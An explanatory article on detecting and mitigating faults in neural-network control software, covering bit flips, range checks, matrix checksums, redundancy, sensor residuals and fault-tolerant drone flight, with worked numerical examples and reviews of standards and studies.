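# Failure detection and impact mitigation in neural-network control software, and why unexpected environmental failures are hard to handle

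## What a fault-tolerant neural-network controller has to do

A neural-network controller is software that steers a physical machine, such as a car, a drone or a robot arm, using behaviour learned from data rather than rules written by an engineer. It is fault-tolerant if the machine stays safe when something goes wrong, inside or outside the computer that runs the network. The subject draws on control engineering and computer science. By 1990 control engineers had methods for keeping a machine under control after a sensor or an actuator breaks, and in 1980 computer scientists had set up a joint committee to agree on terms for the ways computers go wrong. It is unclear how much of this earlier work still applies when the system includes a trained network, and least clear for problems that come from the surroundings, such as fog, glare or an object nobody thought of.

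### The control loop

Every controller of this kind works in a loop. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings. The controller computes a command from the measurements, and actuators (motors, brakes, valves) turn the command into force. The force changes the state of the machine, which the sensors then measure again. Control engineers call the machine under control the plant. Stengel (1990), in *Intelligent Failure-Tolerant Control*, an overview from Princeton University, describes plant and sensors with a pair of equations, which in simplified form are

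x′ = f(x, u, w, p) and z = h(x, n).

Here x is the state of the plant (for example, its position and speed), x′ is the rate at which the state changes, u is the command, w stands for disturbances such as a gust of wind, and p stands for the plant's properties, such as its mass. The sensors output z, which depends on the true state and on a measurement error n. The controller receives only z, so a misleading z leads to the wrong command even if the controller's computation is correct.

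For example, a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h). A camera behind the windscreen delivers ten frames a second, a neural network turns them into steering and braking commands, and the brakes can slow the car at up to 6 m/s². The network is the learned controller, and the car is the plant it controls.

In a conventional controller, an engineer chooses the function from z to u, as a formula or a lookup table, whereas in a learned controller, training produces it. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs match recorded examples (supervised learning), or by trial and error until the network achieves a high score (reinforcement learning). *Testing and verification of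 neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019), a review from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, distinguishes networks that stop learning before delivery from those that continue learning in service. A network with fixed weights acts deterministically, so engineers may be able to analyse it beforehand, but one that keeps changing needs checks while it runs.

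The more important difference is that gaps are harder to find in a network. A reviewer can search a conventional program for the code that handles fog and see if it is missing, but a network has no separate section for fog. It returns a command for every picture, including pictures unlike anything in its training data, and the command may not show that the picture was unfamiliar. Zhang and Li describe an easier case, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which a network replaced a very large table of scores to save memory. The developers could compare the network with the original table, and in simulation it did as well as the table. A driving network can't be checked this way because nobody has a table of correct commands for every road in all weather.

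### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as more or less the same. The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. Suppose a high-energy particle strikes a memory chip in the car and flips one bit of a stored weight. The particle strike is the fault, the wrong weight is the error, and a failure occurs if the car swerves as a result. But if the weight belongs to a neuron that hardly matters for the current image, the error stays in memory without affecting how the car drives.

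That wrong weight is an internal error because it arises in the computer that runs the controller. (Avižienis and colleagues would class the particle as an external fault, since it comes from outside the hardware.) An external error enters through the sensors, the actuators or the surroundings. If the car's speed sensor sticks at 20 m/s while the car slows down, the computer works correctly but calculates with a false number. Here one chain leads to the next, because the sensor's failure is a fault for the controller, and the controller's failure is in turn a fault for the car.

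Suppose the car now drives into fog. The camera, computer and brakes all work, but the network was trained on clear days, so it treats the grey image as an empty road and holds its speed. This is an environmental failure, meaning unsafe behaviour caused by surrounding conditions when no component is broken. A self-test of the components would not detect it.

According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail by departing from its specification or because the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. In the second case, people may recognise the failure only afterwards, from its consequences. Their taxonomy also includes omissions in the description of the environment in which a system will operate. A learned controller's training data largely serve as its specification, so a training set without fog looks like such an omission. Avižienis and colleagues add that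 an external fault usually needs a weakness inside the system before it can do harm. On this reading, the fog is the external fault and the gap in the training data is the weakness. Engineers can build a detector for a particular condition only if someone has thought of that condition, and the people who left fog out of the data either had not thought of it or had not thought it mattered.

### Tolerance, and the time it allows

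Avižienis and colleagues define fault tolerance as avoiding failures when faults are present. It has two steps, detecting the error and recovering from it. Which techniques are suitable depends on the fault assumption, the list of faults that the designers expect. Tolerance can therefore fall short because a mechanism misses faults on the list, or because faults that are not on the list occur in operation. Better engineering of the mechanism helps with the listed faults but may not help with the others.

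Most safety engineers start from IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety functions that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. According to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), the first edition appeared in 1998, after a long argument over whether programmable controllers belonged in safety systems at all. Critics in the 1980s objected that software was less transparent than hard-wired relays and harder to verify, and that its faults could stay hidden until a rare operating condition exposed them. Similar objections are now made to neural networks. The standard has seven parts, the third of which covers software. It grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

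IEC 61508 lists fault tolerance among the properties of a software architecture design. Zhang and Li explain it as ensuring safe behaviour whenever internal or external errors occur, and they derive two tasks from it for both kinds of error, detecting failures and mitigating their impact. IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industry, defines fault tolerance slightly differently, as the ability to continue performing a required function in the presence of faults or errors (the definition is reproduced in Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*). A car that loses its camera and comes to a controlled stop on the hard shoulder meets the first definition but not the second, because it has behaved safely but is no longer driving. In 1990 Stengel separated the two aims as reliability, which means completing the task, and survivability, which means ending the operation safely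 whether or not the task is completed. For a learned controller, survivability is a more modest goal than reliability and usually a more urgent one.

Fault tolerance typically relies on two components. A monitor checks the controller, its inputs or the plant, and raises an alarm if it detects a problem. A fallback controller, simpler than the learned one, then takes over and, in the car's case, brakes. Neither helps if the alarm comes too late, and the latest acceptable time can be calculated.

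Say the fog cuts the view to 50 m and a lorry is standing in the lane. From speed v, with deceleration a, the car needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m. Of the 50 m in view, that leaves 16.7 m, and at 20 m/s the car covers them in

(50 − 33.3)/20 = 0.83 s.

This is the detection deadline, the latest moment at which an alarm still leaves time for a safe response. The camera delivers about eight frames in that time. If the alarm comes half a second after the deadline, the car hits the lorry at 11 m/s, about 40 km/h.

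The real deadline is shorter than 0.83 s, because that figure leaves no time for the monitor's own computation or for pressure to build up in the brakes. At 24.5 m/s (88 km/h) the car needs the whole 50 m to stop, so the deadline is zero. It is also zero at the original speed if the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s². A car that has already slowed to 15 m/s has 2.1 s, or about twenty frames, so a monitor that reacts to the fog itself, before any lorry is in view, can gain a good deal of time. But it has to recognise fog as a reason for alarm, which again depends on the list of expected faults.

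### Where the standards stand

Zhang and Li judged IEC 61508 inapplicable to neural networks because it does not recommend AI techniques. Lundteigen's text, revised in July 2026, still uses the standard's 2010 edition. Standards bodies have meanwhile addressed the problem in separate documents. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, describes using AI inside a safety function, using a conventional safety function to guard an AI-controlled machine, and using AI to design safety functions. The car with a learned controller and a simple braking fallback is an example of the second arrangement.

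TR 5469 describes methods and risk factors, while its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, the project is needed because existing general standards do not comprehensively cover safety-critical AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology. The specification has three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project listing for the first part, announces requirements on processes, methods and architectures. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* covers a part with guidance. The part with worked examples was a committee draft in spring 2026. Voting and comments on it closed on 11 April, according to its ISO/IEC catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*.

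ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, covers safety and AI in road vehicles, and its first edition came out in December 2024. ISO 21448 is the closest match for environmental failures. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though every part works as its designers intended. Zhang and Li had only its 2019 forerunner, whose guidance went no further than driver assistance, where a human still watches the road. ISO issued the full standard in 2022.

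### The evidence in 2019

Zhang and Li examined how far research had come towards the properties in IEC 61508. They searched six digital libraries, screened 950 papers, kept 27 and added 56 more from the reference lists of those 27. The 83 papers date from 2011 to 2018, with 68 from 2016 or later. Zhang and Li sorted them by the properties of a sound software architecture, placing 31 under understandability and five under fault tolerance. None dealt with common cause failure, in which several redundant parts fail together from a shared cause, such as when one faulty camera causes errors in every network that depends on it.

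Three of the five papers on fault tolerance concern the arithmetic inside the network. Q. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2015) saved computation by approximating the less critical neurons. Vialatte and Leduc-Primeau (2017) found that a larger network can make up for faulty computations, and El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) worked out which features of a network determine how well it withstands neuron failures. The other two papers concern the network's surroundings. To detect situations that a network cannot recognise, Rhazali, Lussier and colleagues (2018) combined networks with different training data, parameters and classification methods. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) predicted when a camera-guided drone's controller would fail, using features the controller had learned, so that the drone could discard a doubtful action.

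Zhang and Li made three criticisms of these few studies. They write that existing methods showed that "unexpected environmental failures are hard to detect and mitigate". Many of the methods had not yet been tested in the real world, and although the drone did fly, it had no test oracle, an independent means of deciding whether each outcome was right. Researchers who relied on models or simulations could not prove the model's fidelity, or how closely it matches the real system.

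The complaints are reasonable, but some have less evidence behind them than others. Zhang and Li's examples of unproven fidelity are the studies of approximate and faulty computation. Neither involves a simulated road, so the natural worry about driving simulators needs support from elsewhere. The statement about environmental failures has even less support, because papers about faulty arithmetic are not evidence that fog is hard to detect. That leaves two papers, one on combined networks and one on a drone. Including relevant work that Zhang and Li classify under other headings would add a little. For instance, they list under software testing a method that flags the mistakes of a self-driving car's object detector by comparing successive frames and the two images of a stereo camera, and they note that it does not catch every mistake.

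In their table of remaining challenges, Zhang and Li describe a "lack of studies on unexpected environmental failures", which is different from saying that such failures are hard to handle. A problem is hard if capable people have tried to solve it and failed, and in 2018 hardly anyone had tried to solve this one. Two papers are good evidence of a lack of studies, but poor evidence that the problem cannot be solved.

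## Catching errors inside the computer

A high-energy particle or a dip in voltage can flip a bit. Engineers call this a soft error because the circuit is undamaged and works normally once the program writes the correct bit back. A manufacturing defect can also hold a bit permanently at 0 or 1, which is called a stuck-at fault. In both cases the controller keeps running, but with a number that training never produced. The harm depends largely on which bit changed.

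### From a flipped bit to a wrong command

The common 32-bit format for real numbers has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. It represents a number as

±(1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 127),

where E is the value of the exponent bits read as a whole number. For 0.5, E is 126 (01111110 in binary) and the fraction is zero, which gives 1 × 2⁻¹. A single flip then has these effects:

| Flipped bit | New value |
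|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 2⁻⁶⁵, about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5 plus about 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose this 0.5 is a weight in the car's network, and a neuron multiplies it by an input of 0.2. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the product from 0.1 to 3.4 × 10³⁷, which is far larger than everything else in the neuron's sum. The huge value passes through the following layers and drives the steering command to one of its limits. If the lowest fraction bit flips instead, the product changes by about 10⁻⁸ and the car drives as before.

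Many errors also disappear before they reach the output. A widely used activation function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero, and a pooling layer passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values. Errors that make a value too large are therefore more likely to reach the output than errors that make it too small.

Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, measured how often faults reach the output by introducing them deliberately, a method called fault injection. They summarise the design in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (2025). The team simulated an accelerator, a chip built for the multiplications in neural networks, and ran four image classifiers on it. They flipped 3,000 random bits in each hardware component, one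 per run, and counted a "silent data corruption" whenever the network's top answer differed from its fault-free answer. In one example, the network classified a truck as a bird, with no software crash or error message to warn the rest of the car.

In one of the classifiers, 1.6% of the faults changed the answer when the chip used 32-bit numbers, and 0.28% did with 16-bit numbers. The 2025 summary also lists results from later studies, including two driving networks in which about 0.12% and 0.09% of injected faults reached the output. The number format mattered more than the choice of network. A 32-bit format with 21 bits for range and 10 for precision had 260 times the corruption rate of one with 5 bits for range and 26 for precision, because its upper bits represent enormous values that the network never uses. A designer can therefore remove much of the danger without extra hardware by choosing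 a format that only just covers the necessary range.

Whether a fraction of a percent is low enough to be safe depends on how often faults occur. According to Li and colleagues, ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, allows the car's main chip fewer than 10 soft-error failures in a billion hours. For a million cars that each drive an hour a day, that is fewer than one failure every 100 days. The accelerator is only part of the chip, so its share of the allowance should be smaller, but they estimated that an unprotected accelerator exceeded the whole allowance by orders of magnitude. A major reason was its buffers, which hold data for repeated use, so the chip may read one wrong value many times.

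### Errors that stay in the loop

A controller's mistakes change what its sensors measure next, unlike those of a classifier that labels separate pictures. In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) studied faults in controllers using two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without entering a trap, and the researchers repeated each fault experiment 1,000 times. In the second, a drone flies through indoor spaces using a single camera, and its score is the average distance it covers before a collision.

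In the grid, an error that lasted only one step did negligible damage, because the agent could correct for a wrong move with its next ones. The same kind of error in memory affected every step and did much more damage. For the car, a flipped bit in an intermediate result spoils one frame, or 2 m of travel at 20 m/s, but a flipped bit in a weight spoils every frame until the program reloads the weight.

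Bits stuck at 1 harmed the grid network far more than bits stuck at 0. Its weights contained about seven times as many 0s as 1s, so a bit stuck at 0 often changed nothing, while one stuck at 1 usually made a number larger. In the drone's network, the last layer before the command was the most vulnerable, and the first two were less vulnerable because the pooling after them discarded many wrong values.

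Wan and colleagues also injected faults during training, which matters for controllers that keep learning in service. The network usually recovered from a brief fault early in training, but had too little time to recover from one near the end. To help it recover, their program monitored the reward and made the agent try more random actions if the reward dropped by more than 25% within 50 attempts. Almost all brief faults in the first 800 attempts then became harmless. Random actions would be dangerous on a real road, so this method belongs in a simulator or a closed test area.

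These networks were small. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger ones, with 3 to 7 billion weights. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. The researchers stored the weights as 8-bit integers, as robots with limited memory often do. An 8-bit weight is a whole number from −128 to 127 multiplied by a scale factor, so a flipped bit in that number cannot make the weight jump to 10³⁸. With a scale of 0.01, the weight 0.5 is stored as 50, and the worst possible flip turns it into −0.78.

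With 300 random bit flips in its weights, one of the models still completed 90% of its simulated tasks on average, about the same as with none. But three flips reduced its success from 88% to zero when the researchers calculated which bits most affected the robot's movement and chose those. Each command was only slightly wrong, but the errors added up over some 200 steps. Models that compute a movement in several rounds of refinement needed between 100 and 300 chosen flips. A real robot arm put a block in a bowl in 14 of 20 trials with intact weights, in 16 with 100 random flips and in none with 100 chosen flips. In those trials a collaborator wrote the altered weights into the model, so no physical fault occurred.

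Radiation flips bits at random, so the random trials are the closer comparison for natural faults. They are weaker evidence than they look, because the simulated average comes from five draws of 300 flips, or 1,500 in all. If none of these flips was fatal by itself, we can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.2% of the bits would be fatal if flipped. In a model with 7 billion weights and 56 billion bits, that could still be about 100 million bits. The chosen flips are the relevant comparison for deliberate attacks, in which a program can flip bits in memory by reading neighbouring rows very rapidly, a technique known as Rowhammer.

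BinFI, a later tool by Li and colleagues, searches systematically for dangerous bits. It relies on the observation that a larger deviation usually does more harm. If flipping one bit of a number is harmless, flipping a lower one probably is too, so the tool can find the boundary between harmless and dangerous bits by repeatedly halving the search range. In their tests, it identified 99.56% of the safety-critical bits with much less computation than random injection.

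### How much a network absorbs by itself

Networks usually have more neurons than their task strictly requires, so they might be expected to survive the loss of a few. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, worked out how many. Say the output may be wrong by at most ε, and the intact network is wrong by at most ε′, which is smaller. A crashed neuron sends 0. In a network with a single layer of neurons that each send a value between 0 and 1, a crash changes the output by at most w, the largest weight leading to the output. The network therefore stays within its tolerance if the number of crashed neurons is no more than

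(ε − ε′)/w.

If the allowed error in a steering command is 0.10, the intact network's error is at most 0.04, and w is 0.02, the network can lose any three neurons and stay within the limit. Losing a fourth may exceed it. Spreading the work over more neurons with smaller weights increases the number the network can lose.

The guarantee weakens quickly as layers are added. Each later layer multiplies the worst-case error by the number of working neurons, the largest weight and the steepest slope of the activation function. With 100 neurons, a largest weight of 0.05 and a slope of 1, the worst-case error grows 5-fold per layer, or 125-fold over three layers. Real errors rarely combine so badly, but there are too many combinations to find the true worst case by trying them all. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) calculates that there are about 2 ×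 10⁴⁰ ways to lose 50 neurons out of 150. It replaces the largest weight in the formula with the average one, which gave a safe estimate of the damage in experiments with small random networks and digit recognisers. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) then proves guarantees for small random crashes, provided that neighbouring neurons in a layer behave similarly. It uses these guarantees to derive a penalty term that makes training favour fault-tolerant weights.

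The two papers from 2017 assume that neurons fail independently. This assumption is reasonable for a neuromorphic chip, where each neuron is a separate physical part. On an ordinary accelerator, one multiplier does calculations for many neurons in turn, so a defect in it affects all of them.

In *A Study of Deep Learning Robustness Against Computation Failures*, Vialatte and Leduc-Primeau (2017) tested whether a larger network could compensate for the errors that circuits make when they run at very low voltage to save energy. Their networks recognised handwritten digits, and each value that a layer computed was wrong with a fixed probability. In the pessimistic version, a wrong value could be anything within the permitted range. In the optimistic version, the circuit detected the error and substituted zero. Larger networks could often keep their accuracy when about one value in a thousand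 was wrong, which is a very high rate for digital circuits. Convolutional networks, the usual type for images, could do so at about one in a hundred if the circuit detected the errors. Compensating for errors required more weights, and the number rose faster for networks that had to be more accurate. Each test used only ten random draws of faults, so the thresholds are approximate. Still, the gap between the two versions suggests that detecting an error helps considerably even if the system can't recover the correct value.

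### Range checks

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also prove that if a neuron can send a value of any size, one faulty neuron can make any network fail. A bit flip that changes a value to 10³⁸ comes close to that case. The defence that takes the least computation is to limit the size of the values neurons can send.

Li and colleagues ran their networks on representative inputs without faults and recorded the lowest and highest output in each layer. They widened this range by 10% to allow for new inputs, and any value outside it during operation raised an alarm. The check caught about 92% of the faults that would have changed the answer. The original paper reports a precision of 97.84% for selected networks and formats, and the 2025 summary reports an average of 90.2%. These false-alarm figures are harder to use because the summary defines precision relative to all injected faults, whereas the usual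 definition counts only the alarms. A later tool by Li and colleagues, Ranger, forces large values back into the normal range without raising an alarm. It made eight networks between 3 and 50 times more resistant to errors, with no loss of accuracy and negligible extra computation.

Wan and colleagues applied a range check to their navigation networks and skipped the calculation wherever a value looked abnormal, which has much the same effect as setting the value to zero. Because most weights are close to zero, this introduces little error. With faults in the weights, the check doubled the success rate in the grid and let the drone fly 39% further, while adding less than 3% to the running time.

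A range check can't catch a wrong value that falls within the normal range. This is a serious problem for weights stored as 8-bit integers, because the scale factor is set so that the largest weight uses almost the whole integer range. Nearly every bit pattern is then a plausible weight, and a check on the weights would have missed the three bit flips that disabled the robot model of Gao and colleagues. A check on the neurons' outputs might catch some of the consequences, but an unfamiliar picture can also produce unusual outputs. An alarm could therefore result from either a damaged chip or strange surroundings, which call for different responses.

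### Checksums on matrix products

Most of a network's computation consists of multiplying matrices, and the sums of a product's rows and columns follow directly from the two matrices that go into it. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]].

The correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The program predicts its column sums by adding up the columns of A to get (4, 6), then multiplying that by B to get (62, 72). It predicts the row sums by multiplying A by the row sums of B, (11, 15), to get (41, 93).

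Suppose a fault changes the 50 to 58. The columns of the product now add up to 62 and 80, and the rows to 41 and 101. The sums of the second column and the second row are both 8 too large, so the wrong entry is where they cross. The program can then subtract 8 to restore the 50, without repeating the multiplication. Engineers call this algorithm-based fault tolerance.

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, and the two predictions take another 2n². When n = 1,000, the predictions add 0.2% more multiplications. The percentage is higher for smaller matrices, and the additions and comparisons also take time.

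The method works only if the sums come from undamaged data. Suppose A holds the weights, and a flip in memory turns its 4 into 12 before the multiplication starts. If the program then adds up A's columns, it gets (4, 14) and predicts column sums of 118 and 136 for the product. These match the wrong product, so the check passes. If the developers calculated the correct column sums of A, (4, 6), before delivery and stored them separately, the program still predicts 62 and 72, so it detects the error and can reload the weights from a protected copy.

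Computers round real numbers, so the sums don't match exactly even without a fault, and the program has to ignore differences below some threshold. This lets very small errors pass, though they are usually harmless. Checksums also don't work for the activation functions between the multiplications. For example, ReLU turns −3 and 5 into 0 and 5, which add up to 5, but it turns their sum of 2 into 2.

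Error-correcting memory applies a similar idea to stored data by adding check bits to each group of bits. Gao and colleagues estimate that one check byte for every eight bytes of data would add about 0.9 GB to a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights. The checks also take time to run.

### Protecting the most sensitive parts

If only a few bits are dangerous, a designer can concentrate the protection on those. Li and colleagues examined this approach for latches, the small circuits that hold one bit between two steps of a calculation. They compared three ways of making a latch more resistant to errors. The mildest reduces the failure rate by a factor of 6.3 and takes 1.15 times the area. The second reduces it by a factor of 37 at twice the area, and triplicating the latch reduces it by a factor of a million at 3.5 times the area. By giving the strongest protection to the most sensitive bits,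 they reduced the overall latch failure rate by a factor of 100 with about 20% more latch area.

Gao and colleagues did the same with weights. In one of their robot models, the dangerous bits were concentrated in the first layer of the language network, which holds 3.1% of the weights. With that layer protected, the model still succeeded in 60% of trials after 100 chosen bit flips elsewhere. Protecting the same number of randomly selected weights hardly helped. In a closely related model, they first protected only the part that outputs the movement. This made no useful difference because the search for dangerous bits found others. The method also did not work on a model of a different design, where they protected 14% of the component that generates movements. Designers have to repeat the analysis for each new type of network, and probably after retraining too, since the sensitive bits depend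 on the weights.

### Copies, and what they have in common

The most resource-intensive defence is to run every calculation more than once. If two copies of the controller produce different outputs, there is an error, but the comparison doesn't show which copy is wrong. With three copies, the majority can outvote the faulty one, but this takes about three times the hardware and energy. A single chip can also perform each calculation twice in succession. This detects a brief disturbance, but it can miss a permanent defect, which may produce the same wrong result both times. It will also miss a damaged weight that both runs read from the same memory.

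The car has time to repeat a computation. The detection deadline in the fog example was 0.83 s, and the camera delivers a frame every 0.1 s. If the software discards a suspicious result and waits for the next frame, the car travels 2 m in the meantime. Cost and power are the greater difficulty, which is why Wan and colleagues looked for a cheaper, lower-power method for drones.

Copies help only as far as they fail separately. If each of two copies fails with probability 10⁻³ during some period and the failures are independent, both fail with probability

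10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

Suppose that a tenth of each copy's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a fault in a shared power supply, overheating or a bug in the program that prepared both chips. These common cause failures contribute 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴, and coinciding separate failures add less than 10⁻⁶. The pair is therefore about a hundred times more likely to fail than in the first calculation. Separating the power supplies would help more than adding a third copy that depends on the same supply, which barely helps because the 10⁻⁴ remains.

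Separate hardware doesn't help if the copies contain the same flaw in what they learned. Two identical networks make identical mistakes, so some designers train them differently, with other data, another architecture or another random starting point. How far this restores independence depends on how strongly the networks' failures remain correlated. If each fails with probability p and the correlation between their failures is r, both fail with probability

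p² + r × p × (1 − p).

With p = 10⁻³ and r = 0.1, this is again about 10⁻⁴. To stay below 2 × 10⁻⁶, r must be at most about 0.001. Full independence is unlikely when the networks learn the same task from similar recordings. If neither training set contains pictures of fog, training from a different starting point doesn't make up for their absence. Different data may help more, provided they differ in the conditions that matter.

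A low rate of joint failure is also hard to demonstrate. Showing with 95% confidence that two networks fail together in fewer than 2 in a million cases takes about 1.5 million independent test cases without a joint failure. Wan et al. and Gao et al. tested their networks one at a time, so their results don't show how correlated the networks' failures are.

Training the two networks differently also makes hardware errors harder to detect. Identical copies should agree to the last bit, so any discrepancy is an error. Differently trained networks disagree slightly on almost every frame, so the comparison has to tolerate small differences. They may also disagree completely while both are right, for instance if one steers left of an obstacle and the other steers right. Averaging the two commands would then steer the car into the obstacle. A designer who wants both kinds of protection should instead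 run two identical copies of each network and compare the different networks separately, but that takes at least four computations.

Despite these difficulties, internal errors are the easiest kind to handle in a learned controller, because the correct result is defined as whatever the undamaged network computes from the same input. A second computer can repeat the computation, and comparing the two results will reveal an error even if the engineer didn't foresee its cause. The cause may be a particle strike, an ageing transistor or a defect that nobody has described, as long as it doesn't affect both computers in the same way. The comparison can't detect mistakes caused by fog, because both computers are correctly running a network that learned to drive on clear days, so they return the same command.

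## Catching sensor and actuator faults

A second computer does not reveal a broken sensor, because it receives the same false reading. To find a fault outside the computer, engineers need something else to compare the reading with, usually a model of the plant.

### Residuals

Take a drone with a gyroscope that measures how fast it rolls. At one moment it is rolling at 0.08 rad/s, and the commanded rotor speeds should accelerate the roll by 2 rad/s². The next reading comes 0.01 s later, so the model predicts

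0.08 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.10 rad/s.

A gyroscope reads 0.25 rad/s when the predicted value is 0.10 rad/s. Engineers call the difference, 0.15 rad/s, the residual. If the gyroscope's noise has a standard deviation of 0.03 rad/s, the residual is 0.15/0.03 = 5 standard deviations, which noise alone would very rarely produce.

The designer has to choose an alarm threshold. With normally distributed noise and 100 readings a second, a threshold of three standard deviations gives a false alarm about every four seconds, and one of five gives a false alarm about every five hours. The higher threshold also lets larger faults go undetected. Averaging helps, since the mean of 25 readings has a noise of only 0.006 rad/s, so a constant error of 0.03 rad/s stands out. But collecting 25 readings uses up a quarter of a second of the time allowed for detection.

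Errors in the model do not average out, so the detection threshold must allow for them. Suppose the model may misjudge a motor's thrust by 10%, and noise accounts for another 0.3 N. At a commanded thrust of 2 N, the threshold must be at least 0.5 N, so the monitor misses a motor that has lost 20% of its thrust, a shortfall of only 0.4 N. At 6 N, the threshold is 0.9 N and the shortfall is 1.2 N, so the monitor detects the fault. A 5% loss stays below the threshold at any thrust. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) describes the general case, in which a stronger command helps detection if the fault's effect grows faster than the threshold, and hinders it otherwise.

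The prediction also needs a starting value, which may come from the suspect sensor. Many monitors use an observer, a running model that corrects its estimate by a fraction of each residual. Suppose the fraction is 20%, the gyroscope is the only source of correction, and its reading suddenly becomes 0.15 rad/s too high. The residual is 0.15 rad/s at first, then 0.12, then 0.096. After ten corrections it is 0.016, well within the noise, because the observer's estimate has moved most of the way to the false reading. The monitor therefore has to detect the jump within a few readings or compare the gyroscope with a different kind of sensor.

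### Which part has failed

Detecting a fault means finding that something is wrong, isolating it means finding the part responsible, and compensating for it means changing the control so that the machine can manage without that part. A large gyroscope residual is enough only for detection, because the gyroscope could be faulty, or it could be correctly measuring an unexpected roll caused by a stopped motor.

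Isolation usually takes several residuals that respond to different faults. For the drone, three comparisons might give this pattern:

| Cause | Gyroscope differs from plant model | Gyroscope differs from camera's estimate of roll | Motor speed differs from command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty gyroscope | yes | yes | no |
| Stopped motor | yes | no | yes |
| Broken propeller | yes | no | no |
| Gust of wind | yes | no | no |

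*Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) uses two of these comparisons, detecting motor failures from the speed reported by the motor electronics and propeller failures from observers of the drone's motion. A motor with a broken propeller can still turn at the commanded speed, so its speed alone would not reveal the fault. The last two rows of the table are identical, which causes problems later.

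A controller can compensate for a faulty sensor by ignoring it and estimating the missing value from the others. It can compensate for a weak motor by sending a stronger command or giving the remaining motors more work. *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of InverterBased Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes the conventional arrangement as a diagnosis module followed by a reconfiguration module. The diagnosis module may use a bank of Kalman filters, which are observers that weight each correction by the expected noise. Typically, each filter assumes a different fault, and the one with the smallest residuals indicates the most likely fault.

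Engineers can reconfigure a system after a fault without changing its controller. In "fault hiding", a block between the controller and the machine translates the usual commands into ones that suit the damaged machine. *Fault tolerant controller design for a class of affine nonlinear systems* (2020) uses such a block, called a virtual actuator. *Active Fault Tolerant Control of Grid-Connected DER* (2018), which covers small power sources connected to the grid, points out that the method does not depend on the type of controller. This is attractive for a learned controller, which engineers would otherwise have to retrain and retest for every fault.

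### Three designs that use neural networks

A sensor on every part would make faults easier to isolate, but the sensors would add weight and could themselves fail. Caltech's account of its research on flying vehicles gives the example of an aircraft with nine rotors, each of which might need separate sensors for its structure, motor and wiring. The Caltech team instead estimates each rotor's condition from the way the aircraft flies.

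O'Connell, Cho and colleagues, in *Learning-based Minimally-Sensed Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Flight Control* (2024), call this method Neural-Fly for Fault Tolerance. It gives each motor an effectiveness η between 0 (dead) and 1 (healthy). A plant model predicts the forces on the aircraft if all motors are healthy, and the measured motion yields a residual force y. The program then looks for the values of η that minimise

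Σ (weight × |y − predicted residual|²) + γ × Σ |η − 1|.

The first sum runs over past measurements, with lower weights for older ones. The second runs over the motors and penalises every loss of effectiveness, which favours an explanation with one failed motor over one in which all eight are slightly weak. The program treats a motor as failed if its estimated effectiveness is very low and as healthy if it is high. It then recalculates how to share the work among the motors.

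A neural network predicts the aerodynamic forces that the plant model leaves out. The team trained it on ten minutes of manual flight that included no motor failures or motor speed measurements. During flight, only a small set of numbers that scale the network's outputs keeps changing.

The tests used a real 9.4 kg aircraft with eight rotors, which flew a rectangular course at 7.5 m/s while a program switched off one motor. The new division of work settled within 0.66 s, or about 5 m of flight. With an outer motor off, the mean position error was 48% lower than with the standard flight controller. The average peak yaw error (the unwanted turn about the vertical axis) fell from 12.9° to 7.0°. A version that received immediate notice of the failure kept it to 1.9°, so the detection delay still mattered. These averages come from four failures per controller type. The aircraft's motor electronics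 already reported motor speeds, which the team used only to check its estimates. On such an aircraft, it would be sensible to detect stopped motors from the reported speeds and use the estimates to detect damage that leaves the speed unchanged.

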